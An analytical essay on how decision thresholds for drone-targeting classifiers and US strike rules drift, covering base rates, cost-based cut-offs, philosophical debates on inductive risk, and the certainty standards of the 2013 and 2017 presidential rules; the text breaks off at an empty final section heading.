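# Drift in decision thresholds for high-stakes AI classifiers: the evidence from drone targeting

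## Classifiers, thresholds and the decision to strike

A classifier is a rule or program that sorts cases into classes. A bank's fraud filter sorts payments into suspicious and ordinary ones, and some military systems sort people into "target" and "not a target". Most such programs give each case a score for how strongly it resembles the class sought, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which action begins. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Threshold drift occurs when the evidence required for action becomes weaker or stronger in practice without an accountable decision-maker openly making and justifying the change.

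Drone targeting is a good case for studying drift because a mistake can kill someone and much of the rule-making is documented. Successive US presidents set out how certain operators had to be before a strike outside a war zone, and reporters have obtained details of software that scores people as possible targets.

### The four outcomes

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults contains 20 members of an armed group. The base rate, the share of real targets in the population, is 2%. An agency uses a program to score each adult from their phone records and flags everyone who scores at or above the cut-off. The counts below are invented.

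| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (correct flag) | 49 (false positive) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negative, or miss) | 931 (correctly passed over) | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

People often confuse two error rates from this table. The false-positive rate is the 49 wrong flags divided by all 980 non-targets, or 5%. The share of flagged cases that are wrong is the same 49 divided by the 65 people on the list, or 75%. A spokesman who says the program leaves 95% of innocent people off its list and a critic who says three in four people on the list are innocent would both be correct.

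The gap comes from the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *h* for the share of real targets that the program catches (here 16 of 20, or 80%). The share of flagged cases that are wrong is then

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*]

With the town's figures this is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.016), or about 0.75. In a camp where 500 of the 1,000 adults are fighters, the same program, with the same *f* and *h*, flags 400 fighters and 25 other people, so only about 6% of the list is wrong. An "error rate" is therefore nearly useless unless it comes with its denominator and the population it was measured on.

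Raising the cut-off reduces wrong flags but increases misses. If it is raised in the town until the program flags only 10 of the 20 fighters and 5 of the 980 others, misses rise from 4 to 10 and wrong flags fall from 49 to 5. The share of the list that is wrong falls from three-quarters to a third. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrong flag is compared with a miss, which cannot be determined from the data.

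A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the person is a target only if the classifier is calibrated, that is, if about 80 of every 100 people with that score turn out to be targets.

### From nomination to assessment

A strike requires more than a classifier's flag. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for selecting and attacking targets, describes a cycle whose phases can overlap and repeat. The steps that matter for thresholds begin with nomination, when an analyst or a program proposes a person or place. Analysts open a file on the candidate, and if the risk of mischaracterising it is high, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, though their answer is not binding. A board then checks the candidate against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Validated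 targets go onto a list in order of priority, and planners may draw a "cut line" through the draft list to mark how many targets the available forces can probably reach. The line's position therefore depends on capacity rather than the strength of the evidence.

AI systems such as the American SKYNET and the Israeli Lavender belong to this early stage. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, explains that a model of this general kind would give a likelihood of identification rather than a yes or no. If the model is good, a high threshold reduces deaths from misidentification, but a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

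The next step is identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the instruction for estimating harm to bystanders, makes positive identification the first of five questions that staff must answer before an attack, and the process stops without it. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* quotes the official definition, which requires "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. When the target is a particular person, staff may be unsure whether that person is a lawful target or whether the figure on the screen is that person.

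Analysts then estimate the harm to bystanders. They draw a hazard area around the target, its size depending on the weapon, and look for civilian people and buildings inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise they go up a level, where a different weapon or fuse may shrink the area, and only at the fifth level do they estimate casualties. Even "low" has a threshold inside it: at the first three levels it means that an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. Under the 2015 instruction, a casualty estimate above the limit for the operation made the target "sensitive" and sent the decision to a higher authority. (That limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, is now a Defense Daily "former" measure.)

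The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders not to treat its figures as ground truth. It also takes the identification of the target as given. If that identification is wrong, the person targeted is a civilian whom the casualty estimate never counted. This is a serious omission because, according to a footnote in the same instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification.

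A commander, advised by a military lawyer, decides whether to approve a strike, but some sensitive targets need approval from the defence secretary or president. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out basing the decision solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process". The crew and controllers keep checking the target's identification during the strike, since the scene may change between approval and impact. When a target appears unexpectedly, a forward observer or the aircrew may have to make the harm estimate on the spot, usually as a spoken judgement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that carries more risk.

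After a strike, analysts confirm that the weapon hit and estimate the damage, and later assess whether the attack achieved its purpose. Neither check establishes that the dead person was who the analysts thought, so a direct hit on the wrong person can look like a success. RUSI recommends feeding the findings of these reviews back into the models, which would otherwise keep repeating their errors.

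### The two legal questions

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight a war, requires anyone planning an attack to judge whether the target is lawful (distinction). Even if the target is lawful, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attackers may aim only at combatants, fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Attackers must also take precautions, such as cancelling an attack once it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it, though the ICRC notes that states and lawyers still dispute which precautions are "feasible".

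The main treaty text on distinction requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Read literally, that would forbid nearly every attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that states have never applied it so strictly and that the law fixes no level of doubt at which an attack becomes unlawful. The British military manual, which they cite, applies the rule only when there is "substantial doubt", and does not let it override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

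For Schmitt and Schauss, the amount of doubt an attacker may tolerate depends largely on the value of the target, and increases with what the attack would achieve. They write this as an inequality between expected gain and expected unintended harm, and warn readers not to calculate with it. Just Security emphasized what the attacker could feasibly have found out. A headquarters with days of surveillance footage and no troops in danger may legally need something close to certainty, whatever its own policy requires. These two considerations conflict in a case that drones made common, the planned killing of an important person far from any battlefield, because the target's value is a reason to tolerate more doubt while the time available is a reason to tolerate less.

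Proportionality does not set a fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage either. Extensive expected harm may be lawful when the anticipated advantage is very high, and even a little may be unlawful when the advantage is slight. The test applies to what the attacker expected beforehand, so the death toll alone does not prove whether an attack was lawful.

### A written rule as a classifier

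A rule might permit a strike when the operator is reasonably certain that a person is a fighter. Such a rule uses the facts to classify a strike as "permitted" or "not permitted", and "reasonably certain" is the cut-off. The table of outcomes applies even if no computer is involved. The rule will expose some fighters and some non-fighters to attack, and it will miss other fighters.

The comparison is most useful when the standard changes. If operators could rank all their cases by the strength of the evidence, a lower standard would admit every case that the higher one admitted, plus some weaker ones. Misses could not rise, and the number of innocent people exposed to attack could not fall. An analyst can conclude this without measuring error rates, as long as the ranking, the intelligence and the definition of a target stay the same. In practice they often change. If better cameras arrive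 in the same year as a lower standard, wrong strikes may still become rarer, and an analyst has to separate the two effects.

The comparison also fails in several ways. Unlike a program's cut-off, which an engineer can read from a file, "reasonable certainty" is a phrase open to interpretation. The military lawyer John Merriam, quoted in Just Security, observes that reasonableness may approach certainty at a high headquarters and require much less of a small unit under pressure. The phrase therefore covers a range of thresholds, and the one applied in practice can change without any change to the text.

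Some scholars want the required level of certainty defined more firmly. Schmitt and Schauss describe a proposal by Geoffrey Corn to borrow a range of standards from US search law, from reasonable suspicion for an enemy's regular soldiers and equipment to something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets outside active hostilities. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), which deals with faked images and intercepts, accepts that the law's proof requirement is not a fixed number, but proposes a calibrated confidence statement for the evidence. Neither proposal is law, but either would make a change of standard easier to spot.

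A more serious difficulty is that the table requires each person's true status, and there may be no agreement on it after a strike. Some of the disagreement is about facts and some is about law. Schmitt and Schauss hold that attackers may target any member of an organised armed group, while the Red Cross guidance that they dispute covers only members with a continuous combat function. A group's cook would therefore be a lawful target under their view but not under the guidance. Misses are even harder to count because there is no record of fighters who went unnoticed.

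Bystander estimates should be easier to check because each is a predicted number, but Defense Daily reported that the US apparently did not check them against actual deaths. Larry Lewis, who researches civilian harm, told the publication that such statistics were practical to compile, and necessary because he had seen differences between predicted and actual harm.

Finally, a commander who has permission to strike can still decide not to. The commander may hold back because a living target is a source of intelligence, or because a strike would do too much diplomatic damage. Discretion can also favor a strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list considerations that may outweigh the harm estimate, including the operation's objectives and the risk to friendly forces. The effective threshold, the level of evidence that suffices for action in practice, can therefore be higher or lower than the written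 one.

### The five adjustable parts

An institution that wants to strike more, or less, can adjust any of five things.

- **Required certainty** is how sure the operator must be that the target is lawful and present.
- **The definition of a target** settles who counts as a correct hit. It varies even between allies: the United States entered a reservation to NATO targeting doctrine because it does not define "target" as broadly.
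- **Accepted bystander deaths** are the expected civilian deaths that a commander may approve without going higher, or at all.
- **The score cut-off** is the number at which a program puts someone on the list.
- **Human review** covers who checks a flagged case, with what information, for how long, and with what power to reject it.

Widening the definition of a target is the hardest of these changes to see in the figures, because it reclassifies people from "not a target" to "real target". Recorded false positives can therefore fall even when strikes kill the same people.

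The parts also interact. In the invented town, the program flagged 65 people, 49 of them wrongly. Careful reviewers might throw out 39 of the wrong flags and 1 of the 16 right ones, leaving 25 people, 10 of them innocent. Hurried reviewers might throw out only 9 wrong flags and no right ones, leaving 56 people, 40 of them innocent. The score cut-off is the same in both cases, so an inspector who looked only at the software would find no change.

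## How a threshold weighs one mistake against the other

When the agency in the invented town raised its cut-off, it spared 44 innocent people and missed 6 more fighters. Anyone who prefers the higher cut-off thinks that sparing those 44 people justifies missing the 6 fighters. Decision theory provides a formula for turning such a preference into a cut-off. The formula also works in reverse, so an outsider who knows only the cut-off can calculate the relative weights of the two mistakes that would justify it.

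### From costs to a cut-off

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a person is a real target. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, in the same unit, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person does harm only if they are innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C_FP. Passing them over does harm only if they are a target, so its expected cost is *p*C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

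(1 − *p*)C_FP ≤ *p*C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the two-class case of a general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrongful flag is *r* times as bad as a miss, the cut-off should be *r*/(*r* + 1). Conversely, a cut-off of *t* implies that a wrongful flag is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss.

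| Cut-off | Implied weighting |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | A miss is 9 times as bad as a wrongful flag |
| 0.50 | The two are equally bad |
| 0.90 | A wrongful flag is 9 times as bad as a miss |
| 0.95 | A wrongful flag is 19 times as bad |
| 0.99 | A wrongful flag is 99 times as bad |

Near the top of the scale, a small change in the cut-off greatly changes the implied weight on an innocent person. Lowering the cut-off from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces that weight by about four-fifths, though an official may describe it as a four-point adjustment.

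Working backward from a cut-off gives the ratio of harms that would justify it, which may be very different from the ratio anyone had in mind. An engineer may have picked 0.9 because it was a round number, or because it produced as many names as the aircraft could handle. The harm from each mistake also depends on what follows the flag. If a drone will only watch a house for another week, a wrongful flag does fairly little harm, and a cut-off of 0.1 might be defensible. The harm from a miss is what the commander loses by not acting now, which may be little if the same person will be just as easy to find tomorrow.

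Correct decisions can have costs too. The textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the cut-off for *p* in that case as (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)], where C_TP is the cost of correctly flagging a target and C_TN is the cost of correctly passing someone over. If a wrongful strike costs 9, a miss costs 3 and correct decisions cost nothing, the cut-off is 0.75. If every strike, right or wrong, also does 1 unit of harm to bystanders, the cut-off rises to 10/12, or about 0.83. Expected harm to bystanders is therefore a reason to demand more certainty about the target.

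### Evidence, base rates and the ROC curve

Sometimes an analyst knows how strong the evidence is but not the probability itself. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio *L*, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the person were a target than if they were not. A phone pattern found among 40% of fighters and 1% of everyone else has an *L* of 40. Bayes' theorem combines *L* with the base rate *b* to give the odds that the person is a target:

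*p*/(1 − *p*) = *L* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

Putting this into the cost rule gives a cut-off on the evidence itself. Flag when

*L* ≥ (C_FP/C_FN) × (1 − *b*)/*b*

At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the threshold for *L* is 9 in the camp, where half the adults are fighters, and 441 in the town, where 2% are. The phone pattern would easily meet the threshold in the camp but fall far short of it in the town.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the base rate and the harm assigned to each mistake affect the best decision only through one combined ratio. An agency that starts accepting weaker evidence may therefore have come to think that fighters are more common, or it may have come to care less about wrong flags, and we can't tell which from the cut-off alone. The agency's trade-off between the two mistakes can also change while the cut-off stays the same. If the agency uses the same software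 in the town as in the camp, with *L* still at 9, a person flagged on the weakest evidence has only about a 16% chance of being a fighter. By flagging that person, the agency now treats a miss as more than five times as bad as a wrongful flag.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the trade-offs that one classifier offers, with one point for each cut-off. The horizontal axis is the false-positive rate and the vertical axis is the share of real targets caught. The town's original setting is at 5% across and 80% up, and the stricter one is at about 0.5% across and 50% up. A classifier that guessed at random would follow the diagonal. According to *Cost Curves* (2006), the plot preserves all the performance information about a two-class classifier.

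The steepness of the curve shows the trade-off in loosening the cut-off. Going from the town's stricter setting to the original one catches 6 more fighters and flags 44 more innocent people, or about 7.3 innocent people for each additional fighter. The looser setting is worth using only if missing a fighter is at least 7.3 times as bad as wrongly flagging an innocent person.

Changing the cut-off moves the agency along the curve, whereas better sensors or a better program raise the curve. If a new version flags more fighters and fewer civilians, the technology has improved, but if it flags more of both, someone may just have lowered the cut-off.

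### The last person on the list

Suppose an agency flags 100 people, 80 with a calibrated score of 0.98 and 20 with a score of 0.58. On average, 1.6 people in the first group and 8.4 in the second will be innocent, or 10 in all. The agency can truthfully report that 10% of its list is wrong. A listener might conclude that the agency uses a threshold of 0.9, and so treats flagging an innocent person as nine times as bad as missing a real target.

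That would be a mistake, because each of the last 20 people is 42% likely to be innocent, and a cut-off at 0.58 implies that selecting an innocent person is only about 1.4 times as bad as missing a target. Removing all 20 would, on average, spare 8.4 innocent people and miss 11.6 targets. An agency that weighed the errors at nine to one would remove them.

The threshold applies to each person's own probability, but an average error rate can hide weak cases among strong ones. If the agency found 160 people at 0.98 instead of 80, it could add another 21 who were each 70% likely to be innocent and still report an error rate just under 10%. The 10% error rate that reporters have attributed to Lavender is an average of this sort, so it doesn't by itself show how weak the case was against the last person added.

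### Capping one error first

Agencies may disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, or have only a rough idea of the base rate. In the 1930s the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a way to test hypotheses without knowing either. The user sets a maximum false-positive rate and, among the tests that stay within it, chooses the one with the fewest misses. Neyman and Pearson proved that when both hypotheses are fully specified, the best test again flags cases whose likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off, and the maximum false-positive rate determines that cut-off.

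Someone still has to choose the cap on false positives. Neyman himself wrote in a 1950 textbook that which error is more important to avoid "is a subjective matter". *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (Henschen, 2021) describes an invented experiment in which 25 of 100 rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, develop tumours, compared with 15 of 100 undosed rats. If dioxin were harmless, a difference this large would turn up about 4% of the time. Researchers would therefore announce that dioxin causes cancer if they capped false positives at 5%, but not if they capped them at 1%.

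The choice of which error to cap also matters, and it depends on the default assumption. If a person is presumed to be a civilian, the cap limits wrongful flags. If everyone in a certain compound is presumed to be a fighter, the same procedure limits missed fighters instead, and the rate of wrongful flags has no cap and depends on the evidence.

A cap on the false-positive rate gives each innocent person some protection, because it keeps the average risk for innocent people within the limit wherever the agency applies it. The cost rule lacks this protection because it requires less evidence to flag a man if more of his neighbours are fighters, so his own risk rises with the number of fighters living near him. But a cap still allows more wrong flags as more innocent people are screened. A 1% cap allows about 10 wrong flags in the town and 100,000 among ten million innocent people, most of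 whom nobody had any reason to examine.

### Can an expert report only the probability?

Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the last century over whether technical experts can leave this weighing to someone else. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, maintained that they cannot. Set out in steps, much as Henschen does, his argument runs:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
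2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that it is probable enough.
3. How probable is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements in their role as scientists.

Rudner pointed out that a scientist would demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that their bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

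The third premise states the cost rule in words, and it is hard to fault when a decision depends on the hypothesis. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the first premise. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist "accepts" the hypothesis for all purposes, the decision will be wrong for one of them. The scientist would do better to report the probability and let the doctor and the vet apply their own values.

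Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the scientist must still make a value judgement, now about whether to accept that hypothesis. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability means accepting anything, but he admitted that his view faced "great difficulties". It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which he did not think anyone had, and it looked nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state laws without giving their degree of confirmation.

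The more damaging reply came from Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), who looked at what scientists do before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a set of liver slides from female rats that Dow Chemical toxicologists had dosed with dioxin for two years. Pathologists evaluated the slides for a 1978 study and again in 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree and took votes, with four out of seven counting as a "consensus". Calling every borderline slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and invites stricter regulation, at a cost to industry, while calling them all harmless shifts the risk to the public.

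The higher doses of dioxin left visible liver damage on the slides, so hiding which rats had received it would not have solved the problem. Most of the borderline cases were in those higher-dose groups, and a regulator who later received a tumour rate could not tell how the pathologists had resolved them.

Douglas argues in *Values in Science* (2016) that values may help a scientist decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but may not count as evidence themselves. A pathologist may lean towards "cancerous" on a doubtful slide because missing a tumour would be worse than a false alarm, but should not do so because the result would help a campaign against dioxin.

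Henschen thinks Jeffrey's reply still holds, because the uncertainty from each early choice becomes part of the uncertainty of the final result, which the scientist can report. Pathologists could count the tumours twice, once with every borderline slide as cancerous and once with none, and publish both figures. This is a good answer in principle, but somebody has to keep track of which slides were borderline, and the range has to reach the person who decides.

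### The analyst and the commander

Applied to targeting, Jeffrey's view makes the analyst responsible for estimating probabilities and the commander responsible for weighing one mistake against the other. If an analyst reports that a man is 70% likely to be a fighter, without calling him a target, the commander can use that figure to decide whether to watch, detain or strike him, with a different cut-off for each, and is answerable for the weighting. An analyst who writes only "target" has picked one weighting for all three decisions.

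This arrangement can easily fail. Many programs produce scores that rank people but are not calibrated, so a threshold of 0.7 does not imply any particular weighting of false positives against misses. In other cases, the commander may receive a list of only the people who scored above 0.7. Whoever chose that number has already decided which misses to accept, and the commander can apply a stricter threshold to the list but cannot see who was left off it.

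As with the rat slides, people who label old drone footage to train a program have to make doubtful calls, such as whether a blurred object is a rifle or a shovel. Suppose a man's score is 0.85 if the doubtful sightings count as rifles and 0.6 if they do not. If a commander with a cut-off of 0.8 sees only the 0.85, the case will seem clear. Seeing both figures would show the commander that the decision depends on how the doubtful sightings are labelled.

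Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, argues that the values built into a conclusion may belong to institutions or to people who acted long ago, for example when someone relies on an opaque algorithm. A commander who keeps a contractor's default setting adopts the contractor's weighting of one mistake against the other, perhaps without knowing that there is one. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers make value judgements partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. If an analyst must choose between "moderate" and "high" confidence, the boundary between the two labels is itself a threshold.

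Stating the weighting along with the score is one way to keep it in view. Henschen describes a proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz for seismologists who are 95% sure that no major earthquake is coming. Rather than sound the all-clear, they should tell residents to leave if being at home in an earthquake would be at least 20 times as bad as leaving for nothing. An analyst could similarly tell a commander that a score of 0.8 supports a strike only if killing an innocent man is at most four times as bad as letting a fighter go.

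### Blackstone's ratio and the refusal to trade

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cut-off for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. The ratio cannot determine a standard of proof if it is read, as it sometimes is, as a target of ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The number of errors of each kind also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is, so courts with the same standard could produce very different counts.

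Blackstone was writing about trials, where the defendant is in custody and the crime is usually over, but a fighter who escapes a strike may be about to kill. Suppose he would kill three people on average and every death counts equally. C_FP is 1, C_FN is 3 and the cut-off is 0.25, so the rule would allow a strike on a man who was 75% likely to be innocent. Few people would accept that. The simplest explanation is that counting deaths alone leaves something out, such as the difference between killing a person and failing to prevent a killing.

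Some would go further and say that nothing can outweigh killing an innocent person. Taken literally, this makes C_FP infinite and pushes the cut-off to 1. No identification is ever certain, so a cut-off of 1 forbids every strike. A pacifist can accept that, but those who hold this view and still accept some wars must mean something narrower. They may mean that nobody should knowingly kill an innocent person, or that no benefit can justify killing on weak evidence.

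The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarize, develops the narrower view in detail. He argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, on evidence that clearly outweighs any to the contrary. Beyond that minimum, the certainty he requires rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because he considers killing an innocent person worse than sparing someone who may go on to kill one. In his example, a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, it is enough to be "reasonably confident", and if they seem about to attack many more, "reasonable belief" is enough.

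The cost rule can account for half of this. If killing counts five times as much as letting die, the cut-off for the man who would kill three people rises from 0.25 to 5/8, or about 0.63. But if he would kill thirty, it drops to 5/35, or about 0.14. Preventing that drop requires a floor, a minimum cut-off that holds however large the benefit becomes. No finite pair of costs can produce one, so the floor has to be a separate rule, with the attacker applying whichever cut-off is higher.

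A minimum confidence level below certainty still exposes some innocent people to attack. An outsider can therefore calculate an implied ratio even for an army whose officers sincerely refuse to trade some lives for others. The ratio describes how the army treats people under uncertainty, and the officers could fairly object if anyone presented it as their reason for acting.

### A standard that moves with the target

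Schmitt and Schauss reject Haque's scheme because they think it imports philosophy into the law. They also reject any definitive threshold like those used in criminal or civil trials. They note that the diplomats who drafted the treaty rule on doubt did not settle how much certainty it requires. Under Red Cross guidance, the required certainty depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would do. Schmitt and Schauss even object to the word "positive" in "positive identification", because it suggests a fixed standard that they don't believe exists.

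Their inequality between expected gain and expected harm turns out to be the cost rule in another form. They break the chance of success into the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the weapon kills, and how far the death would produce the military effect the attacker wants. The chance of unintended harm is the probability that the identification is wrong times the probability that the weapon kills. When the target is a person, the weapon is usually as deadly either way, so that term cancels. Write *V* for the value of the military effect, *n* for how far the death would bring it about, and *H* for the harm of killing a civilian by mistake. The attack is then lawful when

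*p* > *H* / (*H* + *nV*)

The product *nV* replaces the loss from a miss, and the attacker works it out afresh for every strike. Schmitt and Schauss would not calculate with it, but invented numbers show how far the standard can move. Suppose *V* is five times *H*. The cut-off is 0.18 if killing a leader would almost certainly disrupt his group (*n* = 0.9), but rises to 0.5 if the group would soon replace him (*n* = 0.2). The only lower limit the two lawyers recognise is that an attacker may not act on speculation.

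A sliding standard does avoid some absurd results. A fixed cut-off of 0.9 would forbid shooting a man who was 80% likely to be about to bomb a market, but would allow killing a man who was 91% likely to be an armed group's bookkeeper.

Outsiders can check very little under a sliding cut-off. An inspector checking a fixed cut-off needs only the probability that staff assigned before the strike, but checking a sliding one also requires *V*, *n* and *H*. These have no agreed unit, and Schmitt and Schauss concede "a significant margin of appreciation" in applying them. If the typical probability behind a strike falls from 0.9 to 0.6 over a year, commanders may have found more important targets or become less careful. They can also lower the standard without changing any rule, by rating their targets more highly.

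An inspector can work backwards from the probability at which a strike was made to the minimum gain that would have justified it. A strike at 0.6 makes sense only if the expected gain was at least two-thirds of the harm of killing a civilian, and a strike at 0.3 only if it was at least 2.3 times that harm. The inspector can then compare these minimum values across cases. A headquarters that struck a courier at 0.4 but, in similar circumstances, spared a senior commander at 0.7 because it was not certain enough has contradicted itself. This comparison is possible only if staff recorded the probability and the target's value beforehand, and they can apply the inequality without doing so.

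Some military lawyers may not see this as a defect. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a body of legal work, meant to prepare armies for large-scale war, that puts institutional discretion and operational speed ahead of outside scrutiny.

The vagueness is harder to sustain when weapons select targets without a human operator. The subject generated significant discussion when lawyers and technical experts met in May 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). A commander can weigh a target's importance without putting a figure on it, but the designers of a program that applies a sliding standard by itself have to specify how it should trade the value of a target against the risk of killing a civilian. An inspector with access to the program could then examine that weighting.

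## How certain the rules required operators to be

Anyone who programs a weapon to select its own targets has to express the required certainty as a number. US presidents have set the thresholds for human operators in words, mainly "near certainty" and the weaker "reasonable certainty". They have replaced the rules for strikes outside war zones three times since 2013.

Each set of rules contains two certainty requirements. The presence requirement sets how sure operators must be that the right person is at the place they are about to hit, and the no-harm requirement sets how sure they must be that no civilian will be hurt. Many accounts merge the two into a single "near certainty standard", which hides what changed in 2017, when the presence requirement reportedly fell while the written no-harm requirement stayed the same.

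### Obama's rules of 2013

President Obama issued the first set, the Presidential Policy Guidance (PPG), in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). It governed "direct action", meaning lethal strikes and capture raids. Before a lethal strike, an agency needed near certainty both that the target was present and that non-combatants would not be injured or killed. It also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no reasonable alternative existed.

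For a named suspect, the presence requirement meant that officials needed near certainty both that the individual "is in fact the lawful target" and that he was where the strike would land. An informant can be right that someone is staying in a certain house but wrong about who he is, so confidence about location does not guarantee confidence about identity.

The Obama White House attached no percentage to near certainty. It told the agencies that conduct strikes to write "harmonized" procedures for assessing it, which left them to set the threshold in practice. The wording was different for the earlier decision to put a suspect on the list. Senior officials from several departments had to consider whether they could "conclude with confidence" that he met the criteria, taking into account credible evidence that he did not. If "confidence" is a lower bar than near certainty, an agency could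 be nearly certain it had found a man but only fairly sure he belonged on the list. According to Just Security, the standard for deciding who was a terrorist target came from lower-level military rules.

The president approved each operational plan, which authorised an agency to conduct strikes. The agency's head could then approve a named suspect if the other department heads agreed unanimously and the president had been told. If the department heads disagreed or the suspect was American, the case went to the president. Within 48 hours of a strike, the agency had to summarise in writing why it had judged that the strike met the criteria.

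Both certainty requirements applied "absent extraordinary circumstances". If a target appeared unexpectedly, an agency could ask the president to approve a one-off plan, and the president could authorise a lawful strike outside the guidance. The largest exception was for "areas of active hostilities", which the document's full title excluded from its scope. The administration could apply that label to a place.

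### Trump's rules of 2017

President Trump replaced the PPG with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), or PSP. The Biden administration released a censored copy in 2021 after a court order. The no-harm requirement is uncensored and still reads "near certainty". The sentence on the target's presence is censored between "Direct action should be" and "the intended target of the action". Human Rights Watch (2017), relying on reports about the still-secret rules, described the new presence standard as reasonable certainty and warned that the change made unlawful civilian deaths more likely.

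Whether a lower presence standard would lead to more civilian deaths depends on how the two requirements fit together. Just Security notes that the presence requirement concerns only whether a particular person is there. If everyone in a building is a lawful target, the law of war does not forbid a strike on the group just because the leader may be out. In that case, strikes under a lower presence standard would kill more fighters who were not the intended target, but no additional civilians.

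Analysts may mistake a civilian in the building for the leader. On a broad reading, the no-harm requirement protects him too, because operators can't be nearly certain of harming no civilians unless they are nearly certain that the target is not one. The requirement could also be read narrowly, as protecting only bystanders. If, for illustration, near certainty means 95% and reasonable certainty means 80%, the broad reading keeps the chance that the target is a civilian at or below 5% whatever the presence standard, while the narrow reading could let it rise to 20%. The narrow reading is a realistic worry because the military's method for estimating civilian harm assumes that the target has been correctly identified.

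The PSP also moved decisions down the chain of command. An agency submitted "operating principles" for a single target or "a persistent campaign of direct action", and these set the level at which officials could approve operations. The president had to approve the principles if the terrorist group was new, and in some other cases that are redacted. Otherwise, the agreement of departmental deputies was enough. According to Human Rights Watch, this ended the top-level vetting of each strike. Agencies could also propose "variations" from the policy standards "where necessary", including from both certainty requirements.

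### The exception for adult men

When the Biden administration reviewed how these rules had worked, officials found that the operating principles for certain countries often made an exception to the no-harm requirement, according to a New York Times report carried by Gulf News. Operators still needed near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but only "reasonable certainty" for civilian adult men. *Charlie Savage's Twitter Archive*, a collection of the New York Times reporter's posts, summarises the finding as a policy that was stricter on paper than in practice.

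A competent estimate of certainty already reflects whether an unknown man near a terrorist suspect is more likely to be a fighter than an unknown woman or child, so that difference doesn't justify the exception. If most unknown men at such compounds are fighters, the analyst will already be more confident that a strike will harm no civilian man. Lowering the required confidence as well either counts the same fact twice or gives less weight to a civilian man's death. With the illustrative figures, going from 95% to 80% cuts the implied weight on that death from 19 times the harm of a missed strike to 4 times.

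The exception for men may have been partly practical. Men are harder to clear of suspicion from the air, so requiring near certainty about them might have blocked most strikes in some places. Even if that was the reason, the exception was still a decision to accept more deaths among civilian men in return for more strikes.

The exception also removed a safeguard for men whom analysts misidentified. Under the PPG, operators needed near certainty to meet the presence requirement, which protected a civilian man mistaken for the target. On the broad reading, the no-harm requirement gave him the same protection. If the press reports are right, operators in a country with the exception needed only reasonable certainty to meet either requirement for him.

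### Biden's rules and their repeal

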